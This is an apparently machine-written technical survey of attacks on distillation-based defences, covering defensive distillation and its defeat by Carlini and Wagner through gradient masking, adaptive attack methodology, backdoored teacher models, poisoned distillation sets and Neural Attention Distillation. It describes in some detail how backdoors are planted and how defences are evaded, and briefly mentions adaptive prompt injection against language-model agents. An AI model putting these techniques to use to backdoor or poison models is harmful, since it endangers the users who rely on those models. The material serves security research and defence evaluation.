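# Adaptive attacks on distillation-based defences when the teacher may be compromised

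## How distillation works as a defence and what makes an attack adaptive

Knowledge distillation is a way of training one neural network, the student, to match the outputs or internal features of another, the teacher. Engineers use it mostly for compression, because a large model costs a lot to run and a small student that imitates it can keep most of its accuracy. Security researchers found a second use for the same procedure. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed it against inputs that an attacker has subtly altered to make a classifier err. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) proposed it for purification, meaning the removal of a hidden behaviour that an attacker has already trained into a model. Both are distillation-based defences: the defender protects a model by training it as a student. (The phrase "distillation defence"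 also names methods that stop outsiders from copying a model by training on its outputs, which Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) discuss in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, and that is a different problem.)

In all such defences, the student imitates the teacher's outputs whether they are right or wrong, so an attacker who can influence those outputs may be able to attack the student through the defence itself. How well this works depends on which parts of the process the attacker can tamper with and how much they know about the defence.

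### What the student copies

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its standard form by dividing each logit $z_i$ by a number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

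Given a photograph of a car, a teacher might produce logits of 6, 2 and 1 for the classes car, lorry and carrot. At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01. At temperature 4 they are about 0.60, 0.22 and 0.17. The classes stay in the same order, but the two wrong ones have a much larger share of the total. These probabilities are the soft labels. A hard label would give only the class "car", whereas the soft label also shows that the teacher assigns a higher probability to lorry than to carrot. Hinton and colleagues argued that such ratios among the wrong answers hold much of what a trained model has learned about how to generalise.

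The student trains on a distillation set, the collection of inputs on which it learns to match the teacher. Its loss usually has two terms. In the notation that Wang and Zhao (2025) use in *BackWeak*, slightly simplified, it is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(y, p_S) + \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, is small when the student gives a high probability to the true label $y$. The second, the distillation term, measures the distance between the teacher's soft labels $p_T$ and the student's $p_S$, both at temperature $T$, and is zero when they agree. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the gradients from soft labels, which shrink as $1/T^2$. Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two terms.

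A higher temperature trains the student more strongly to match the teacher's ranking of the wrong classes. Suppose a student gives the car photograph logits of 6 for car, 1 for lorry and 2 for carrot, which wrongly ranks carrot above lorry. Swapping the last two logits would correct the ranking but leave the cross-entropy unchanged. The distillation term, including its factor $T^2$, is about 0.01 at temperature 1 and about 0.20 at temperature 4.

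Training a small network to imitate a large one can transfer much of the large network's accuracy. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the large network that Hinton and colleagues trained made 67 test errors, and a smaller network trained without regularisation made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's soft labels at temperature 20, it made 74.

Now suppose an attacker has altered the teacher so that its logits for the car photograph are 2, 6 and 1, which makes lorry the top class. The true label is still car, so the two terms of the loss conflict. At temperature 1 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the loss is lowest when the student puts about 0.51 on car and 0.49 on lorry. At $\alpha = 0.9$, those values are about 0.12 and 0.88. True labels protect the student only as far as the defender weights them, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results by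 weighting them considerably less than the soft labels. A distillation set may also have no true labels, in which case $\alpha$ is 1 and the student learns only from the teacher.

The gradient also shows this. For class $i$, the soft-label term contributes $(q_i - p_i)/T$, where $q_i$ is the student's probability and $p_i$ is the teacher's, and this expression does not include the true class. At temperatures much larger than the logits, minimising the soft-label term comes close to matching the teacher's logits directly.

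In some variants, the student matches the teacher's internal features instead of its final probabilities. With language models, distillation usually means training the student on answers the teacher generates for a set of prompts. In each case, the student still depends on the teacher's output.

### Perturbations and backdoors

Attackers can make a classifier fail in two ways. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to one input, which the attacker computes to make the model misclassify it. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) add in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that the altered input still resembles a valid one to a human. The attack takes place at test time, when the model is already in use, and leaves the model unchanged.

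A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model, and the trigger is the input pattern that activates it. A typical trigger is a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner of a 32 × 32 image. After training, anyone who adds the square to an image gets the output the attacker chose, while the model behaves normally on images without it.

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on inputs that no one has tampered with. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker gets the intended output, and researchers use the same term for perturbed inputs. Wang and Zhao's formal definition of a backdoor sets a floor under both. For a classifier $K$, a trigger $\eta$ and a target class $y_t$,

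$$\Pr[K(x) = y] \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[K(x \oplus \eta) = y_t] \ge 1-\delta$$

where $x \oplus \eta$ is the input with the trigger added and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small. Neither number means much alone. A ten-class model that answers "lorry" to everything has an ASR of 100% for that class and a clean accuracy of about 10%, and nobody would deploy it. In the other direction, a defence that brings the ASR down to chance by ruining the model has not protected anything.

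Wang and Zhao also require that a clean model not respond to the trigger. Some perturbations push almost any input towards one class, even in a clean model. If an attacker uses such a pattern as the trigger, the student may respond to it after distillation even if it inherited no backdoor from the teacher. Wang and Zhao argue that this explains part of the success of earlier attacks on distillation. It is easy to check for this by adding the trigger to a clean model's inputs and counting how often the model predicts the target class. A high ASR on a student is evidence of an inherited backdoor only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline.

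### Why distillation should remove a backdoor

Distillation is expected to remove a backdoor because the student's loss is averaged only over the distillation set. If that set is clean, none of its inputs contain the trigger, and a backdoored teacher answers such inputs normally. Nothing in the loss therefore rewards the student for reacting to the trigger. This argument is strongest for a student that starts from random weights, because a student that starts as a copy of the backdoored model also has to unlearn the backdoor.

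*INK* (2023) tested four existing backdoor attacks against several kinds of distillation and found that they mostly failed to reach the student. It explains that those attacks need access to the victim model's training data, which an attacker who controls only the teacher does not have. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports a similar result for language models, where earlier backdoors mostly did not transfer because their triggers consist of tokens that rarely occur in ordinary text. But both papers also present new attacks that do reach the student. Nobody had designed the earlier attacks to survive distillation, so their failure is weak evidence for the defence.

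The reverse argument applies when the teacher is clean but the data are poisoned. Suppose an attacker adds images with a trigger and a false label to the distillation set. The trigger does not affect the clean teacher, which still favours the original class, so the distillation term trains the student towards the correct label. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) say this is why people have presumed distillation from a clean teacher to be safe, and then challenge that presumption.

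A student can also learn from soft labels about inputs it was never shown. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the MNIST distillation set and trained a student on the other nine digits. The student got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set wrong, mostly because its bias for that class was much too low. After they raised the bias, it got 14 wrong, so it recognised 98.6% of the threes without having seen one in training. The teacher's soft labels for the other digits had conveyed what a 3 looks like. A white square in a corner is harder to convey this way, because a 3 shares strokes with an 8 or a 2 and the square shares nothing with a clean photograph. The argument that a student can't learn a backdoor it is never shown holds if the teacher's outputs on clean inputs contain no trace of the backdoor, but an attacker who knows about the distillation can try to put one there.

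### Four places for the attacker

An attacker can interfere with distillation at four points.

- The teacher's weights. Someone trains a backdoored model, uploads it to a public repository such as Hugging Face, and waits for a developer to download it as a teacher. Wang and Zhao assume an attacker of this kind, who does not know the student's architecture, the loss, the temperature or the victim's data.
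- The teacher's outputs in transit. The teacher is intact, but something between it and the student changes the labels. For example, a developer has the teacher label a million images overnight and stores the soft labels on a shared server, and an intruder edits the file before training starts.
- The distillation set. The attacker contributes images to a collection that a developer scrapes from the web. Ma and colleagues study images that look like a deer to a person and that a clean teacher already classifies as a frog. With a trigger in the corner they become lessons in the backdoor, and the teacher itself confirms them.
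- The test input. The attacker touches nothing during training, and adds a perturbation to a photograph before submitting it to the finished student.

In the first two positions, the teacher is compromised in the strict sense that an attacker has altered its weights or outputs. The student cannot tell the two apart because it receives only inputs and labels. A defender sometimes can, by rerunning the teacher on a sample of inputs and comparing its answers with the stored ones. This exposes edits to the stored answers but not a backdoored teacher, which will give the same answers both times. The comparison is harder to interpret with commercial models. As Libon and colleagues point out, providers may filter, truncate or summarise an output before the customer receives it, so a difference between what the model produced and what the customer received need not look suspicious.

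In the third position, the teacher is unmodified but its labels can still be misleading, so checking the teacher alone cannot rule out an attack. Every backdoor attack requires the fourth position, access to the student's inputs, as well as one of the other three, because a backdoor does nothing until someone presents the trigger.

### What makes an attack adaptive

An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. An oblivious attack runs as though the defence were not there. Assuming a knowledgeable attacker follows the old security principle that a system's protection should not depend on keeping its design secret, because defenders cannot count on that secrecy.

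The main study of how to test against such attackers is *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020). They circumvented all thirteen of the defences they examined, which were designed to resist adversarial perturbations and came from leading machine-learning conferences. Accuracy under attack fell well below the published figures. Adaptive tests had been close to non-existent in 2017 and had reached about a third of defences in 2018. Almost all of the thirteen papers reported such tests, but the tests were not carried out well enough.

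Stopping an attack that ignores the defence is weak evidence that the defence is robust. Tramèr and colleagues explain why with an informal theorem, which states that for any attack, it is possible to build a non-robust defence that stops it. Results against older attacks are useful as a sanity check, but Tramèr and colleagues recommend moving them to an appendix.

One case from Tramèr and colleagues is Mixup Inference, a defence that blends each incoming image with other images and averages the classifier's logits over the blends, in the hope of diluting any perturbation. Without the defence, the classifier kept 42.5% accuracy under attack. With it, accuracy was 63.4% under an oblivious attack and roughly 57% under the original paper's adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues treat results this close together as a red flag, because knowing the defence should nearly always help an attacker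 substantially. When it does not, the most likely explanation is a poor attack. The original adaptive attack had averaged several perturbations, each from an attack that had not worked. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in their attack, so that the gradient at every step accounted for it. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, which reduced the defence's apparent gain from about 21 percentage points to 1.4.

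*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates adaptive prompt injections (malicious instructions in the text that a language-model agent reads), sometimes scores lower than a fixed injection. This happens mostly where the defence is so weak that a blunt command already works and a subtler one works slightly less well. A low score for the adaptive attack is not evidence of robustness in these cases. It is safer to report the best result that any attack obtained on each target, including the simple ones.

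Adaptive attacks can also fail because the optimisation is too short or poorly tuned. The original test of one defence, an ensemble of deliberately diverse models, stopped after ten optimisation steps. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence without any special insight into it. Tripling the step size cut accuracy under attack from 48% to 26%, using 250 steps cut it to 10%, and adding repeated runs and a second kind of attack cut it to 0%.

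Another common fault is an attack objective that does not match what the attacker wants. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes defences that add a dummy class to a classifier to absorb attacks. Standard attack software is designed only to raise some wrong class above the right one, so it stops once it has raised the dummy class. That result does not harm the defender, so the defence looks stronger than it is.

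Tramèr and colleagues conclude that attacks should be as simple as possible and that people have to fit them to each defence by hand, because no automated tool is enough. They claim only that the published tests had not shown the thirteen defences to work, not that the ideas behind them are worthless. Later work supports their conclusions. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past twelve defences for language models, most of them at success rates above 90%, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that the average attack success rate on one model rose from 21.7% to 41.8% when adaptive attacks replaced fixed ones.

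These lessons carry over to distillation with one complication. An attacker who perturbs a test input acts after the defender has finished, and can try the attack on the deployed model or a close copy. An attacker who tampers with a teacher or a distillation set must act before the student exists, and so can adapt to the defender's procedure but not to the model it produces. An attack that works well on the teacher may not work on the student, which is the mismatch of objectives again. Some attackers deal with this by imitating the defender's distillation to train a surrogate student, which stands in for the real one.

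It also makes testing slower. Each trial of such an attack can require a whole training run, whereas a test-time attack needs only a few hundred gradient steps, so researchers will usually have tried fewer variants before they report that a defence held. A successful attack shows that a defence fails under the test conditions, but an unsuccessful one may mean that the defence works, that the attacker's search was too short, or that the defence hides the gradients the attack relies on (gradient masking) and leaves the model as easy to fool as before.

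## Defensive distillation and the attacks that defeated it

In November 2015, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It seemed to stop almost every adversarial perturbation they tried. Eight months later, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a small change made the same attack succeed again. Researchers worked out in unusual detail why the defence had looked strong.

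### The procedure and its first results

The defence has four steps.

1. Train a teacher on the labelled data, with its softmax at a high temperature $T$.
2. Run the teacher over the same training images at temperature $T$ and record its soft labels.
3. Train a student of the same architecture on those soft labels alone, again at temperature $T$.
4. Deploy the student at temperature 1.

Papernot and colleagues used distillation to make a classifier smoother rather than smaller, so the student is as large as the teacher. A hard label pushes a network to put all its probability on one class, even for a badly written 7 that looks like a 1. A soft label can instead assign 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 1, and they expected a student trained on such labels to react less sharply to small changes in the image.

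They supported this with a calculation. Write $p_i$ for the probability of class $i$, $z_i$ for its logit and $x_j$ for one pixel. Then

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{l \ne i} p_i\, p_l\, \frac{\partial (z_i - z_l)}{\partial x_j}$$

For fixed logits, the factor $1/T$ makes the output less sensitive to every pixel as the temperature rises. Papernot and colleagues supposed that training would build this low sensitivity into the weights, so that it would remain when the temperature was set back to 1. They acknowledged that this step needed further formal analysis.

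They experimented on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), uses the derivatives above to find the pixels that most raise the score for a chosen wrong class, and changes those pixels strongly. It stops after at most 112 changes, about 14% of the pixels in an MNIST image. They took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to get each one classified as each of the nine other classes, making 900 attempts per network.

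| Distillation temperature | ASR on MNIST | ASR on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At temperature 100, only four of the 900 attack attempts on MNIST succeeded. At temperature 20, clean accuracy fell slightly on MNIST, from 99.51% to 99.05%, and rose slightly on CIFAR-10.

JSMA changes a few pixels by a lot. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) instead tested the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. With a step of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the attack fooled an ordinary MNIST network on 88.03% of the 10,000 test images, but fooled a student distilled at temperature 100 on less than 1.5%.

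Neither test was adaptive. In the original paper, Papernot and colleagues wrote that even an attacker who knew about the defence had no clear way to exploit that knowledge. They also noted that adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so a skilled attacker can compute them on a separate network, but they did not try this attack against the distilled student.

### Why the gradients vanished

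The sensitivity calculation holds the logits fixed, but training changes their scale. A network trained at temperature 100 has its logits divided by 100 before the softmax, so it needs logits about 100 times larger to give a confident answer, and training pushes it to produce them. The student matches the teacher at the same temperature, so its logits end up on the same scale. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at temperature 100.

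At deployment the temperature returns to 1, so the logits are no longer scaled down. Suppose an ordinary network gives a car photograph a logit of 6 for car and 1 for lorry. Ignoring the other classes, the gap of 5 makes the probability of lorry about 0.0067. If an attacker narrows the gap slightly, that probability rises at a rate of about 0.0066 per unit, which is small but enough for an attack to follow.

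In a student distilled at temperature 100, the logits would be around 600 and 100. The gap of 500 makes the probability of lorry about $e^{-500}$, or $7 \times 10^{-218}$. The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computer stores a zero, as it would for any gap above about 104. Every term in the formula for the derivative multiplies the probabilities of two different classes. At least one of them is now zero, so the whole derivative is zero. The fast gradient sign method then has no sign to use, and JSMA cannot rank the pixels.

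Papernot and colleagues had seen these tiny gradients and interpreted them as a sign that distillation had made the network smoother. On CIFAR-10, the average gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images at temperature 100, compared with 8 for the undistilled network. They had also run their software at 32-bit precision for speed.

This is gradient masking, which does not remove the model's errors. A classifier chooses the class with the largest logit, and multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change which is largest. If a perturbation takes the gap between the car and lorry logits from 5 to −1 in one network, it takes the gap from 500 to −100 in a copy with scaled logits, and both networks classify the image as a lorry. A real student is not an exact scaled copy of an ordinary network, so distillation could still have moved the boundaries between classes. Testing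 this required an attack that did not depend on the lost gradients.

Saturation may also explain the result of a control experiment in the original paper. Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network on labels that assigned 0.9 to the correct class and 0.01 to each of the others, and JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time. They concluded that distillation worked because of the teacher's information about similar classes. But a network trained at temperature 1 can fit these labels with a logit gap of only about 4.5, since $\ln(0.9/0.01) \approx 4.5$. Its softmax does not saturate, so the attack can still use its gradients.

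### The Carlini and Wagner attacks

Carlini and Wagner first examined why JSMA failed. The version that Papernot and colleagues had run on distilled networks used derivatives of the probabilities, which had vanished. An earlier version used derivatives of the logits, which do not vanish, but it also fails because it treats a change in any logit as equally important. Larger logits make this flaw worse. For example, if altering a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and that of a very unlikely class by 15, the attack rejects the pixel, even though the unlikely class would still have a probability of practically zero.

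Carlini and Wagner's remedy used the defence's temperature, $T$, which an informed attacker knows. They divided the student's logits by $T$ before the softmax, which returned them to an ordinary scale and restored the gradients. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. At temperature 100, the modified attack reached its chosen class on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. The same attack on an undistilled network succeeded 86% of the time and changed about 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner designed their changes for distilled networks and say the comparison is not entirely fair, so the results do not show that distillation weakened the network. They do show that the 0.45% success rate in the original test was a very poor measure of how easily the student could be fooled.

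The following month they published a more general attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that moves an image $x$ into a target class $t$, by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The function $f$ measures how far the target's logit lies below the largest of the others. With $\kappa = 0$, it reaches zero when the two are equal. For the distilled car photograph, $f$ starts at 500 and falls by one for each unit the gap narrows, however large the logits are. The calculation does not use the softmax, so the attacker does not need to know the temperature. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms, and the attack searches for the smallest value that works.

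The loss on logits worked better even against an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for $f$ on an ordinary MNIST network. When they chose the most difficult target class for each image, the loss on logits succeeded on every image, while three of the candidates that used probabilities succeeded on between 17% and 59%, depending on how the attack kept pixel values in the valid range.

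They built versions of the attack for three measures of distortion: $L_0$, the number of pixels changed; $L_2$, the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images; and $L_\infty$, the largest change to any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. All three succeeded on 100% of images, with and without distillation at temperature 100. The table gives the average distortion for randomly chosen target classes.

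| Attack | MNIST, undistilled | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undistilled | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| $L_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. This slightly understates the relative gain on CIFAR-10, where the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distortions rose by about 80%. But the undistilled network was so fragile that the distortions remained small even after this increase. A change of 0.023 is about 6 steps on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, which few people would notice.

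Varying the temperature gives better evidence. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and first ran JSMA, whose success fell quickly as the temperature rose, as in the original paper. They then ran their own stronger $L_2$ attack over the same range. If higher temperatures had made the networks more robust, this attack should have needed more distortion as the temperature rose, but the correlation between temperature and average distortion was −0.05.

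Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using the student's gradients. They computed high-confidence adversarial images on an ordinary network and then tested them on a distilled one. The parameter $\kappa$ sets the margin by which the target class must win, so a larger $\kappa$ produces images that the network misclassifies with higher confidence. Nearly all the images transferred between two ordinary networks once $\kappa$ reached about 20, whereas transfer to the distilled network reached 100% only at a $\kappa$ of 40. Distillation therefore made transfer somewhat harder, but the attacker could compensate by using a larger margin.

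### Simpler attacks were enough

The attack on logits became the standard explanation for why defensive distillation failed. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, argue that a simpler attack was enough. Others had already found that a targeted version of the fast gradient sign method gets past the defence, but could not explain why. Katzir and Elovici argue that defensive distillation blocks attacks that push an image away from its true class but is unsuited to stopping attacks that pull it towards a chosen class.

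The student's extreme confidence hides the gradient from a non-targeted attacker but not from a targeted one. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit is again the network's probability minus the label's. Suppose a saturated student gives the car photograph probabilities of 1 for car, 0 for lorry and 0 for carrot. A non-targeted attacker tries to raise the loss for the label "car", and the gradient is $(1,0,0) - (1,0,0)$, which is zero. An attacker who wants "lorry" tries to lower the loss for that label, and the gradient is $(1,0,0) - (0,1,0) = (1,-1,0)$, which is as large as it can be.

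This is hard to reconcile with Carlini and Wagner's report that earlier attacks failed on distilled networks, since some of those attacks were targeted. The likely reason is numerical. A program that computes the probability of lorry, rounds it to zero and then takes the logarithm gets an infinite loss and a useless gradient. Numerically careful software combines the two operations and obtains the gradient $(1,-1,0)$. Part of the defence's apparent strength may therefore have depended on how the attacker's code computed a logarithm. Carlini and Wagner also found that the fast gradient sign method still failed when they divided the logits by $T$, and they could not explain why. Saturation alone does not account for this, because the division should undo it.

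Katzir and Elovici conclude more broadly that a network which blocked all targeted attacks could no longer learn, because these attacks use the same kind of gradient as training does. That follows if blocking means removing the gradient. But a defence can also keep the gradient and force the attacker to change the image more, as adversarial training (training on perturbed images) tries to do. Their argument is a good reason to distrust defences that hide gradients, but it does not rule out robust classifiers in general.

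Defensive distillation later became a standard target for new attacks. *TEAM* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), for instance, presents an attack that approximates the network with second derivatives as well as first ones, and lists defensive distillation among the defences that the attack defeats.

### Attempts to rescue the defence

Papernot and McDaniel, who co-wrote the original defensive distillation paper, conceded in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could evade the defence by transferring examples from an undefended network. They also accepted that optimisation attacks succeeded because the defence masked gradients instead of reducing errors. Their revised version keeps the teacher and the student but trains both at temperature 1 instead of a high temperature.

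This version transfers a measure of uncertainty from teacher to student. The defender runs each training image through the teacher about 20 times, with randomly chosen neurons switched off each time, and records how much the logits vary. The student has an extra outlier class for suspicious inputs. Each image's training label for the student splits the probability between the correct class and the outlier class, with more going to the outlier class if the teacher's logits varied more. With the setting Papernot and McDaniel chose, the image with the greatest variation gets 0.9 for outlier and 0.1 for its true class, and an image with half that variation gets 0.45 and 0.55. They also added a term to the student's loss to counter very small perturbations.

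They tested the student on MNIST with a version of the fast gradient method, with JSMA and with Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack. These attacks fooled an undefended network on 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of images. The student correctly classified, or rejected as outliers, a large fraction of the images from the two older attacks when the $L_2$ distortion was below 4. The optimisation attack could still evade the defence when $\kappa$ was between 2 and 2.5. The attacker chooses $\kappa$, so this weakness is more serious than the narrow range suggests. The defence also reduced clean accuracy from 98.41% to 97.28%.

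The evaluation was much better than the one in 2015. Papernot and McDaniel also computed adversarial examples on surrogate networks, some undefended and some trained with the same defence, and found that these fooled the student about as often as direct attacks did. If the defence had only masked the student's gradients, the transferred examples should have fooled it more often than direct attacks did. But they used only existing attacks, none of them designed around the outlier class or the way the labels were made. They themselves called the evaluation preliminary.

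*Improving Defensive Distillation using Teacher Assistant* (Mandal and Guo, 2023) returned to high temperatures and added a third network, the teacher assistant. The idea comes from model compression, where a medium-sized network learns from a large teacher and then teaches a small student. In this defence all three networks have the same architecture and train at the same temperature, so the assistant only adds one more round of distillation. Mandal and Guo tried temperatures from 1 to 40 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacked every network with Carlini and Wagner's $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks, and measured robustness by the average perturbation needed.

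Mandal and Guo report that the assistant improved robustness in most cases and that further rounds could improve it more, with very little effect on accuracy. These attacks are a far better test than JSMA because saturation does not stop them. But the perturbation an attack finds is only an upper bound on the smallest one that exists, and a higher average can mean that the search did worse on that network. A larger average perturbation also does not mean that the attacks failed, since Carlini and Wagner had already shown on CIFAR-10 that distortion can rise by 80% while every attack still succeeds.

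The teacher was uncompromised in all these experiments. The defender trained it on clean data, and the attacker altered only the test image and exploited only distillation's effects on the student. Papernot and colleagues explicitly left attacks during training to future work. Their procedure would have offered little protection against such attacks, because it never trains the student on true labels.

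## Neural Attention Distillation, where the teacher comes from the backdoored model

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), a purification method from Li, Lyu and colleagues, begins with a model that already has a backdoor, whereas defensive distillation begins with a clean teacher. Suppose a company pays a contractor to train an image classifier and later suspects that the contractor planted a trigger. The company has some images it trusts, but too few to train a good classifier. With NAD, it fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on those images to make a teacher, then trains the original to imitate that teacher. The teacher is derived from the attacker's model and may still contain much of the backdoor, yet in the published tests the student lost most of it.

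### Matching attention maps

The method has three steps.

1. Fine-tune a copy of the backdoored model on the clean images for 10 epochs (passes through the data). This copy is the teacher, and its weights stay fixed from then on.
2. Take the original backdoored model as the student and train it on the same images, with one loss term for the true labels and another for matching the teacher's attention maps.
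3. Stop after a few epochs and deploy the student.

In the main experiments the clean images amounted to 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

A convolutional layer outputs a stack of channels, each of which is a grid of numbers showing how strongly one learned feature responds at each position in the image. An attention map collapses the stack into a single grid. (It has nothing to do with the attention layers in language models.) If $F_i$ is the grid for channel $i$ and there are $C$ channels, the version that Li and colleagues mainly used is

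$$A(F) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_i|^2$$

Squaring gives the strongest responses the most weight. The network in their experiments has three groups of layers, and the defence compares the teacher's map with the student's after each group $l$:

$$L_l = \left\| \frac{A(F_T^l)}{\|A(F_T^l)\|_2} - \frac{A(F_S^l)}{\|A(F_S^l)\|_2} \right\|_2, \qquad L = \mathrm{CE}(y, p_S) + \beta \sum_{l} L_l$$

Dividing each map by its own norm removes differences in overall size, so only the pattern of responses counts. The weight $\beta$ sets how much matching the teacher counts relative to fitting the true labels.

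For example, in a layer with three channels, the student might respond to a clean photograph with 3, 1 and 0 at the centre and 0, 0 and 2 at a corner. The third channel belongs to the backdoor and reacts weakly to whatever is in the corner. Summing the squared responses gives an attention map of 10 at the centre and 4 at the corner, or 0.93 and 0.37 after normalisation. In the teacher, fine-tuning has halved the third channel's response, so the map is 10 and 1, or 0.995 and 0.10 after normalisation. The two normalised maps are 0.28 apart, and the student can reduce that distance by responding less to the corner.

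NAD's success depends heavily on its use of attention maps. Li and colleagues tested it on BadNets, the standard attack with a small patch in the corner, matching either attention maps or the raw activations of every channel. Matching attention maps reduced the ASR to 3.81% (their main results give 4.77% for the same attack), but matching activations left it at 98.44%. Fine-tuning without distillation reduced it to 17.18%, so matching activations preserved the backdoor better than not distilling at all. One possible reason is that the two models' activations differ little on clean images, in which case matching them would keep the student close to its starting weights.

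*Neural Attention Distillation* argues that attention maps succeed because they sum over channels. Clean images hardly activate the backdoor's neurons, so, on this account, a loss on each channel separately has little effect on those neurons, whereas a loss on the sum passes gradient to every channel. But the derivative of $|F_i|^2$ is $2F_i$, so the gradient a channel receives is proportional to its own response. The explanation can therefore hold for channels that clean images activate weakly, as in the example above, but not for those they never activate, which receive no gradient.

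### Results on six attacks

Li and colleagues tested NAD against six backdoor attacks. BadNets and Trojan both use a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, and in Trojan the attacker derives the patch from the network itself. Blend mixes random noise into the whole image, SIG adds a wave pattern, and Refool adds what looks like a reflection in glass. The clean-label attack leaves the labels of its poisoned images correct and adds adversarial noise to the images so that the model has to rely on the trigger. The Refool test used traffic signs, and the other five used CIFAR-10.

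They compared NAD with fine-tuning alone, fine-pruning and mode connectivity repair (MCR). Fine-pruning deletes neurons that clean images rarely activate, then fine-tunes the model. MCR looks for a safer model along a path between two sets of weights. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | MCR | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 17.18 | 99.73 | 4.65 | 4.77 |
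| Trojan | 100 | 71.76 | 41.00 | 41.25 | 19.63 |
| Blend | 99.97 | 36.60 | 93.62 | 64.33 | 4.04 |
| Clean-label | 99.21 | 75.08 | 29.88 | 32.95 | 9.18 |
| SIG | 99.91 | 9.18 | 74.26 | 1.62 | 2.52 |
| Refool | 95.16 | 14.38 | 63.49 | 8.76 | 3.18 |
| Average | 99.04 | 37.36 | 67.00 | 25.59 | 7.22 |

NAD reduced average clean accuracy from 83.50% to 80.83%, about as much as the other defences did. With clean data amounting to 1% of the training set instead of 5%, NAD left an average ASR of 35.93%, and with 20% it left almost none.

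Small gaps in these results may be noise. Li and colleagues also tried attention maps that average over the channels instead of summing. Averaging only divides the map by a constant, which the normalisation cancels, so the two versions should train the same student. Yet without the squaring, the two versions had ASRs of 12.28% and 6.89% on BadNets after five epochs. If the code followed the formula, chance differences between runs can change the ASR by five percentage points. That is much smaller than the gap between 37.36% and 7.22%, but larger than NAD's deficit against MCR on BadNets and SIG.

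### Why a flawed teacher can clean its student

On the clean-label attack, the ASR was 75.08% after fine-tuning and 9.18% after NAD, even though NAD's teacher was a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored model. The student therefore appears to have ended up with a weaker backdoor than its teacher. However, 75.08% is only an estimate of the teacher's ASR, which could be higher or lower, because Li and colleagues fine-tuned the baseline until it converged and the teacher for just 10 epochs.

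A clean distillation set gives the student no direct way to copy the teacher's response to the trigger, so the paradox is weaker than it looks. But this does not explain why the student loses more of the backdoor than it would through fine-tuning on the same images. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning weakens the teacher's response to the trigger and strengthens its useful features, and that distillation takes the same change further in the student.

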